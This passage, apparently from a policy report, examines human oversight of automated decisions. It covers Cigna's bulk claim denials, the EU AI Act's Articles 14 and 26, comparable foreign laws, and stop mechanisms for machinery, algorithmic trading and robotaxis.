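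Chinese medical rules also leave the final decision to a doctor. Standards that the health ministry issued in 2017 treat AI-assisted diagnosis only as a reference and require a qualified doctor to make the final diagnosis. Rules on online medical services, issued in 2022, bar AI software from replacing the doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. This ban is stricter than requiring a doctor's signature, because a doctor who approves a prescription written by software still breaks it. Inspectors can also check whether an app generates prescriptions more easily than whether a doctor was paying attention. However, the ban means that doctors spend time on routine prescriptions that software could draft safely.

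California passed a narrower rule for health insurance, SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use software when they review whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on that ground. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve claims by itself. This difference is sensible because patients rarely need protection from an approval, and it leaves doctors more time for cases where a mistake would hurt someone.

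### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

A review system at the American insurer Cigna shows how these tests differ. Its software, PxDx, compared the code for a medical test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that were not on an approved list. The company's doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, which examined internal records with The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

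At the average speed, the 300,000 claims would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours. For requests to approve treatment in advance, Cigna's internal dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes, according to an article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At that pace, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or roughly 60 doctors working full-time for the two months.

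Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said it was used after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it.

If the reported account is accurate, the reviews would fail most of the tests. The comparison is hypothetical because the European, British and Chinese rules do not apply to Cigna's American customers, and SB 1120 came after the reviews.

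| Test | What the person must do | Result for the Cigna reviews |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | Have authority and competence, and consider all relevant data | Fail: the doctors were qualified but did not open the files |
| SCHUFA ruling | Decide without giving the software's output a determining role | Fail: former staff described denial as automatic once the software had flagged a claim |
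| Amsterdam appeal ruling | Have a demonstrable influence on the individual case | Fail: one action covered a whole batch, with no sign that anyone contacted the patients first |
| UK draft guidance | Meet five criteria for each decision | Fail on review and on use of the data, if the software made a "decision" at all |
| Chinese rules for judges and doctors, by analogy | Take the decision and be responsible for it | Unclear: a doctor signed, and the rules do not say how much she must do first |
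| California's SB 1120 | Consider the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and their circumstances | Fail: the doctors saw none of these |

The speed matters as evidence, because nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. It does not itself break any of these rules, since none of them sets a minimum time. A doctor who took ten minutes but looked only at the two codes would still break them by not reading the history.

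Cigna's best defence would be under the UK guidance. If PxDx only matches codes, the company could argue that people made the decision when they wrote the list, just as a shop decides which cards to accept. But the denial letters were about individual patients. In one, Cigna told Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, that his $350 blood test was not "medically necessary". Whether a test is necessary depends on the patient's symptoms and history, and a list of codes cannot take all of these into account. The draft guidance does not settle how complex a fixed rule can become before applying it counts as evaluating a person.

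Cigna's arguments would help it less in California, because SB 1120 covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, and applies to reviews both before and after treatment. In a lawsuit over the PxDx reviews, two Californian members of Cigna's plans rely on an older state standard that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims, according to The Hospitalist.

### The moral crumple zone

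A further objection applies even when a doctor signs each letter herself. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had had little chance to practise in because of automation. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes.

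In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the company's safety culture. The company had designed a job in which someone watches a car drive itself for hours and must react within seconds if something goes wrong.

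A final decision rule can do the same to the loan officer who signs two hundred refusals a day, or to a medical director whose employer chose the software, the list and the number of cases. Elish's argument suggests that a legal rule should require more than a signature, though it does not show that human decisions are worthless.

One response is to require a minimum review time. One doctor could then no longer sign 60,000 denials a month, and insurers would reconsider which claims are worth denying. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. If so, a genuine review would have cost more than it saved, and Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test. Alan Muney,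 who helped create PxDx, defends bulk denials by arguing that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care. A minimum time would not ensure a real review, because a doctor could let the time pass without reading anything. Some claims, such as exact duplicates, also need only a few seconds.

Another response is to require reviewers to record their reasons. A record of what its employees checked for each driver would have helped Uber in Amsterdam. Written reasons also expose mistakes. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer could see the flaw, and Cigna eventually paid. But language models can now produce a plausible paragraph of reasons for every file in a batch. A written reason is therefore better evidence that a person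 reviewed the file if it mentions something absent from the software's output, such as what the patient said on the phone. Even a reviewer with time to write may defer to the software, as experiments on human oversight have found.

Making the organisation liable addresses Elish's concern most directly. Under the GDPR, the company that controls the processing is responsible for the decision whichever employee signed it, and the €825 million fine is on Uber rather than on its risk team. A company facing such a penalty has a reason to give reviewers enough time and to protect those who disagree with the software. China's court opinion instead places final responsibility on the judge, who did not choose the software and may not be able to examine how it works. The judge therefore has a reason to read the draft carefully, but the supplier has no reason to improve the software.

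An organisation could also stop pretending that a person decides. UK law often allows it to say openly that software took the decision and to offer a human review on request, so that no employee takes the blame for a decision she did not make. Some evidence suggests that such reviews can change results. A congressional committee chair's letter to Cigna about PxDx cited figures showing that about 80% of certain denials of advance approval were overturned (ProPublica), though the figures came from a different kind of review. But few people ask for a review. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and at that rate about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone opening the file.

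## Oversight built into high-risk systems: the EU AI Act and similar laws

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a condition for selling a high-risk system, whereas a right to a review helps only people who ask for one. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A second AI system may help monitor the first, but it cannot be the overseer. Having a committee approve the system before launch is not enough either, because the duty covers the whole period of use.

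Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act says human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight must also address risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter using a tool built for warehouse jobs to choose accountants.

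The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. This gives providers a lot of freedom. One company might build a screen that forces the user to open each file, while its competitor writes "users should open each file" in the manual. Both have identified a measure, but the second works only if the deployer enforces it. The legal article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting oversight and other safeguards to different levels of risk.

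The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
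- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The fourth ability lets an overseer refuse to use the system in a particular case, before it has produced anything, as well as override its output. Reversing an output goes further than disregarding it, because it means undoing an output that has already had some effect. For the fifth ability, halting the system, the Act does not require a physical button or specify how fast the halt must be, how to test it or who may restart the system afterwards.

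The second ability is unusual for a statute because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. It is also modest, since the provider must enable people to stay aware of the bias but does not have to show that they resist it.

### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. If a football stadium lawfully checks arriving fans against a list of banned supporters and the system flags a man, the stadium may not turn him away on the basis of the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. To keep the burden low, the Act's preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the preamble, it can also be enough for the system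 to record the two verifications in its logs.

The check is only as good as the guards' independence from each other. If the second guard sees that the first has already clicked "confirmed", he has a reason to agree, and both are looking at the same blurred image anyway.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception removes the check where a mistake does the most harm, because a false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation. A government could defend the exception by arguing that a lone officer on night patrol cannot wait for a colleague.

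The police face another check when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are initially identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that let somebody outside the deploying organisation halt a use that has already begun. The police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

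### What the deployer must do

A stop control is of little use if nobody on duty has the authority to use it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The first three resemble the test for human review under data protection law. Support is a less familiar requirement, but a reviewer who must check 400 files in one afternoon arguably lacks it. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no staffing level.

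Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This duty to suspend goes further than Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to stop the system. Banks are deemed to meet the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law.

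The Act's training rules have become looser for staff in general, but not for overseers. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have only had to take measures that support staff understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the stricter rule that overseers must be knowledgeable about AI.

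### Screening job applications

Suppose a logistics company receives 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. It has bought software that scores each CV, shows a recruiter the top 200 and emails a rejection to everyone else. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

The recruiter's involvement does not stop the system from being high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems rather than a reason to classify them differently. Under data protection law, however, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so an employer with a conscientious reviewer may avoid that article while remaining subject to the AI Act.

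The Act does not prescribe particular features. This is one reasonable way for the two companies to comply:

| Ability | Software provider supplies | Employer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Instructions stating which jobs and languages it tested, with error rates; an alert when scores shift suddenly | A recruiter who has studied the instructions; a weekly look at who gets through |
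| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning, and a screen that shows the CV before the score | Training with planted errors; enough time per file |
| Interpret | The main factors behind each score, and a note that 70 does not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well | Someone who knows what the job involves |
| Disregard, override, reverse | Access to all 3,000 CVs, and a way to promote a candidate or withdraw a rejection | Authority to do this without a manager's permission |
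| Stop | A control that halts scoring and holds unsent rejections | Staff who can sort applications by hand; a rule on who may restart the software |

Oversight is hardest for the 2,800 applicants whom the recruiter never sees. If she reads only the top 200 CVs, she can remove unsuitable people but cannot rescue a good candidate whom the software marked down for a career break. She would need to sample the rejected CVs. If she reads 100 of them at random and finds five suitable people, the software has probably missed about 140. At three minutes per CV, this takes five hours. The provider can make sampling easier by adding a button that draws the sample, but only the employer can give her time to read it.

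Stopping the software also may not fully solve the problem. If the recruiter notices the fault after the software has sent 1,400 rejections, halting it protects only the applicants still waiting. The company also needs to reverse the 1,400 rejections, which requires a record of who received what. Holding the remaining applications in a queue is a safe state only for a while. If the jobs start on Monday and nobody has time to read the applications, the company may fill the jobs with people its managers already know.

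### When the duties apply

The oversight duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on the unfinished standards and the late creation of national authorities. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

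Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a CV-screening product in November 2027, it may keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Most software changes often, so the exemption may be short-lived in practice, but it gives providers a reason not to improve old products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

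The Omnibus also allows other laws to take precedence over Article 14. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can limit the Act's requirements for regulated products because those products' own safety rules protect people equally well. Machinery, which has long had rules on emergency stops, now falls almost entirely under its own regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by August 2028.

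Official guidance on oversight has been slow to appear. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Omnibus requires guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The Commission had planned to develop guidance on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations.

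More detail is likely to come from a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments open until 7 October. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then go into the next version.

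DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. It divides oversight into review after the fact, intervention when an alert sounds and continuous monitoring. It lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. Other sections cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias and keeping biometric reviewers independent of one another. Another covers systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to run without it.

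### Oversight that works, or only the chance of it

Suppose the CV software has every feature in the table and the employer has assigned a trained recruiter with full authority, but she accepts every ranking without opening a CV. Nobody has overseen the system, yet it isn't obvious that anyone has broken the Act, because the provider built a system that she could have overseen and the employer assigned a competent person.

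Scholars saw this problem before the Act was final. Lena Enqvist analysed the Commission's original proposal in *"Human oversight" in the EU artificial intelligence act* (2023). In her reading, it largely left providers to decide what should be overseen, when, and by whom. Johann Laux similarly found in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the Act addressed overseers' competence but gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

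Laux also distinguishes human involvement that is constitutive of a decision from involvement that corrects one. This resembles the difference between final decision power and override, and Article 14 accepts both arrangements. Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by having them justify their decisions, share them with others and serve for limited periods.

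The clause on automation bias raises a narrower version of the same difficulty. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that a legal requirement of awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A recruiter who has passed a quiz on automation bias may still accept 200 rankings in an afternoon because her targets leave her no time to check them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

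The text gives some support to the weaker reading, that the Act requires only the opportunity for oversight. Systems must be designed so that people *can* oversee them, oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks, and the five abilities apply "as appropriate". Melanie Fink's *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise treats the article as a requirement on how providers design systems, which leaves the oversight itself largely to deployers. A provider cannot control how a customer's staff work, so it would be harsh to fine it for a recruiter's carelessness.

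The word "effectively" supports the stronger reading, because it would add little if a working override button were always enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective only if she has enough power over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. A provider can supply much of the power and knowledge, but self-control and intentions depend on the overseer and her employer, so it is hard to see how Article 14 alone could guarantee them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and objects that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works.

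The most plausible reading seems to fall between these two. Effectiveness can be a property of the design that a provider tests with ordinary users before sale. If the provider plants 50 obvious errors in a trial and the recruiters catch only two, people cannot effectively oversee that product, whatever its manual recommends. If recruiters catch 45 in the trial but only two at the logistics company, the employer is probably at fault, and the question is whether it gave them the "support" Article 26 requires. Neither the courts nor the Commission has yet endorsed this reading, though the draft standard's section on testing for automation bias lends it some support.

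### What the rejected applicant gains

Article 14 gives the applicant no power of her own, since only the employer's staff can use the controls. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (2021), Fink criticised the lack of remedies in the proposed Act, which then gave affected people no right to complain.

The final Act is somewhat better. Employers that use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about applicants must tell them so. Anyone who believes that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. Article 86 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's original text, also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers most Annex III uses if the decision has legal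 or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these gives the applicant a right to have a human look at her application again. She has to use the GDPR for that, and Article 22 won't help her if the recruiter was meaningfully involved. An explanation could still be useful evidence. If the company tells her the software ranked her 2,914th and the recruiter read only the top 200, she knows no human considered her application.

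It is not entirely clear when a person can first demand an explanation under Article 86. The article has applied since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, an employer can argue that it has no effect until December 2027.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about the system when their work requires it, although under the Omnibus their requests now go through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could compare a year of the software's rankings and find a bias against career breaks that no single applicant could prove.

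### Similar laws in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, its equivalent of high-risk systems, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan assessment. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Brazil's Senate approved a bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. In 2026, Japan and Singapore issued non-binding guidance that covers AI agents.

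| Text | Control clause | Who must provide it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Five abilities for overseers, including override and stop | Provider and deployer | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | "Human management and supervision" of high-impact AI | Businesses that develop AI or offer it in their services | Up to 30 million won (roughly €20,000), for disobeying an order to correct a violation |
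| Vietnam's AI law | Human control over, and ability to intervene in, all decisions and behaviour of AI systems | Everyone the law covers, with design duties for providers of high-risk systems | Administrative or criminal; the government sets the fines by decree |
| Brazil's bill | Human supervision of high-risk systems, and a right to human review | Developers and those who supply or use the system | Up to 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of turnover; suspension of the system |
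| Council of Europe convention | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | States that ratify it | None for companies; states report to one another |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Human judgement in the work of agents | Developers, providers and business users | None |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Human approval at significant checkpoints | Organisations that deploy agents | None |

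The Korean clause is very short. It appears in a list of duties alongside risk management and record-keeping, and the statute does not mention an override or a stop control. The science ministry can fine a company for neglecting supervision only after it has investigated and ordered a correction, and the company has ignored the order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €60 million, about 3,000 times the Korean maximum. The gap is narrower for small and mid-sized companies, because their EU maximum is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

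South Korea also treats human involvement differently when it classifies systems. When the law took effect, the ministry indicated that it would consider whether a person takes part in the final decision, and gave highly automated self-driving cars as the main current example of high-impact AI. Under this approach, the logistics company might avoid the duty of human supervision by arguing that its recruiter takes part in the final decision. This saves effort if the recruiter really decides, but it exempts the systems that most need supervision if she only clicks "accept". The EU's draft guidelines avoid that result.

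Vietnam's principle is the broadest in the table. Read literally, it would require people to be able to intervene in every decision of every AI system, including a spam filter that blocks thousands of emails an hour. The more practical duty requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can supervise and intervene. Unlike the AI Act, the law also requires deployers to compensate victims if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules. The deployer may then be able to recover the money from the provider. Systems already in use before March 2026 generally have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance.

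The Brazilian bill would do the most for the rejected applicant. It would impose duties on companies and give rights to people affected by high-risk systems, including the rights to an explanation, to contest the decision and to have a person review it. The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of technology, so companies could argue that a review is impractical. Still, the applicant would hold the right herself and would not depend on a recruiter deciding to override the system.

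The convention refers to "oversight", not "human oversight", so a state could satisfy the clause partly through regulators or audits. It addresses governments, which choose how to carry it out and have more latitude for private companies than for public bodies. It does require accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, and procedural safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

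Japan's guidelines and Singapore's framework have less legal force than the EU AI Act but are more specific about agents, which the EU drafters hardly had in mind when they wrote Article 14. Japan's industry and communications ministries asked companies to keep human judgement in the process when agents act on their own. Singapore's more practical framework, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions in advance, having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.

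Suppose the logistics company replaced its CV software with an agent that searches for candidates, interviews them by chat and sends offers. Under Singapore's approach, the recruiter would approve each offer and rejection before it went out, but not each message. She could properly review the offers, of which there might be 40, but the 2,960 rejections would be too many. The framework also advises organisations to check regularly whether their human oversight is still effective, an instruction that Article 14 does not contain for deployers.

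## Stopping systems that act faster than people or cannot safely halt

Critics of human control often say that it defeats the purpose of an autonomous system, since a machine that must wait for people is no longer autonomous. This objection combines four problems, each with its own remedies:

- **Speed.** The system does its damage before anyone can react.
- **Lost contact.** A person wants to stop the system but cannot reach it.
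- **Dangerous halts.** Stopping the system causes harm, as when a car brakes to a standstill on a motorway.
- **Cost of approval.** Asking a person before every step takes so long that the system is no longer worth using.

Armed forces meet all four, as the debate over missile defence and jammed drones shows. Factories, stock exchanges and taxi companies do too, and much of the law on stopping their machines is older than any AI statute.

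### Emergency stops on machinery

Suppose a factory robot lifts 80-kilogram castings with an electromagnet. A worker sees a colleague step under the arm and hits the emergency stop button. If the button cut all power, the magnet would drop the casting on the colleague.

The international standard for such buttons is ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, and that the machine then stop without creating additional hazards. A note adds that equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may need to keep running. The standard allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts. A category 1 stop uses the power to brake in a controlled way, then removes it once the machine is still. The trade magazine Control Design describes a third kind of stop, category 2, which leaves the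 power on afterwards and so suits routine pauses better than emergencies. A sensible design for the robot would be a category 1 stop with the magnet on a separate power supply.

Under the standard, a worker must be able to press the button without first considering what will happen next. The worker may have half a second to think, so the designer, who had months, has to work out the safe state in advance. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a halt in a safe state, but doesn't say the overseer must be able to use the stop control without weighing the consequences. An overseer who has to wonder whether stopping the software will lose a day's work is likely to hesitate.

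The standard also covers restarting, which Article 14 does not address. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset must not restart the machine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has similar rules and applies from 20 January 2027. The emergency stop must be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. The regulation exempts hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. It also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so machinery law deals with speed mainly through protections that do not rely on human reactions. For example, a press that closes in a fifth of a second will crush a hand before anyone reaches the button, so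 a guard or a light sensor has to prevent the accident.

The regulation requires a remote-controlled vehicle on a building site to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. A broken radio link therefore stops the vehicle even if the driver cannot send a command.

The regulation also limits what remote supervisors may do. The supervisor of a self-driving dumper in a quarry may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the dumper must not be able to run while the supervisory function is off. Designers must also limit the need for operators to intervene, because people are often hurt reaching into machines. Unlike machinery law, AI law tends to assume that more human involvement makes a system safer. Machinery law can rely on less involvement because the dumper works in a fenced area or carries sensors that detect people, and its control system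 must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", whereas few AI agents have such clear boundaries.

### Cancelling every order at once

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software malfunctioned, even though staff could see that it was malfunctioning. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer tracked whether a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

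| | Total | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 |
| Shares | 397 million | 8.8 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $10.2 million |

At the average rate of loss, a five-minute meeting about whether to disconnect would have cost Knight $51 million. This is a rough estimate, because the loss built up unevenly and its final size depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

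Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the technology team looked for the fault, the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to them. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Employees seem to have lacked this guidance more than the technical means to disconnect the system.

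An automatic limit would have acted faster than even a decisive employee. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a linked limit would have stopped the orders in under a second. People had their best chance to act before the market opened at 9:30, because an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at 8:01 that morning.

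EU law on algorithmic trading now combines human and automatic stops. MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, requires firms to control their trading algorithms, and Regulation 2017/589 supplies the details. Article 12 of the regulation requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel the orders of one faulty algorithm and leave the rest. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms don't need a single button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders. Firms may withdraw them gradually to avoid disrupting the market.

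A kill function cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. Cancelling open orders can also do harm. A firm that has just bought a million shares and placed orders to sell them would lose those sell orders and still hold the shares, exposed to a fall in their price.

Article 18 of a companion regulation, available from the FCA as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself, for example because it has lost its connection. Exchanges must also be able to cancel orders after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. An exchange can therefore stop a firm's orders even when the firm's own system has failed.

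Article 15 of Regulation 2017/589 requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat, to contain faults that develop too quickly for people to react. When the strategy reaches the limit, the system switches off automatically until a designated employee switches it back on. This takes far less human time than approving each trade, because people are needed only after something unusual has happened.

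### Where a driverless car should stop

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. On a busy road, some risk remains wherever the car stops.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. The Associated Press reported that one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that help was on its way and eventually got out alone. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to leave because of heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Gioino (2026) reports that others spent up to two hours on overpasses and elevated roads.

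Police said nobody was hurt, but in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), the Chinese news outlet Jiemian describes videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. If so, the cars stopped as designed. Stopping in lane may be the best choice for one faulty car, but a hundred cars doing so at once can block a city's roads and strand more passengers than the company's staff can rescue.

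Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in place. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, and the robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

National rules differ in who may order a stop:

| Place | When the car cannot continue | Who can order a stop | Status |
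|---|---|---|---|
| UK | It asks the person in charge to take over and must cope safely if nobody responds; cars with no such person need a licensed operator | The person in charge, if there is one; police; ministers can suspend a model's authorisation | Automated Vehicles Act 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| Germany | It enters a minimal risk condition with its hazard lights on | A human "technical supervisor", at any time | In force since July 2021 |
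| China | A safety officer takes over, in the car or remotely | The safety officer; local authorities, which approve remote operation | Trial guidelines of December 2023, alongside city rules |
| California | It follows the company's plan for dealing with emergency services | Emergency officials can clear an area; the motor vehicle department can restrict or suspend permits | New rules adopted in April 2026 |
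| Texas | It must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails | The state motor vehicle department can suspend a company's authorisation | Authorisation required since May 2026 |

German law treats lost contact much as the Machinery Regulation does. If the radio link to the supervisor breaks, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor can always deactivate the car, but if she proposes a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, such as driving around an obstacle into the path of a cyclist, the car must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition instead.

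Under the Chinese guidelines, a remote safety officer may be responsible for at most three driverless taxis. That ratio is ample when cars fail one at a time, but when 100 cars stalled in Wuhan, at least 33 officers would each have had to deal with three sets of worried passengers. A remote officer also cannot help if the fault prevents the car from moving. Beijing put a hold on new autonomous vehicles a few weeks later, according to Gioino.

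American regulators have concentrated on autonomous cars that block emergency services. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, describes a "pattern" of such incidents and demands a solution from manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas will require emergency response plans after robotaxis obstructed responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

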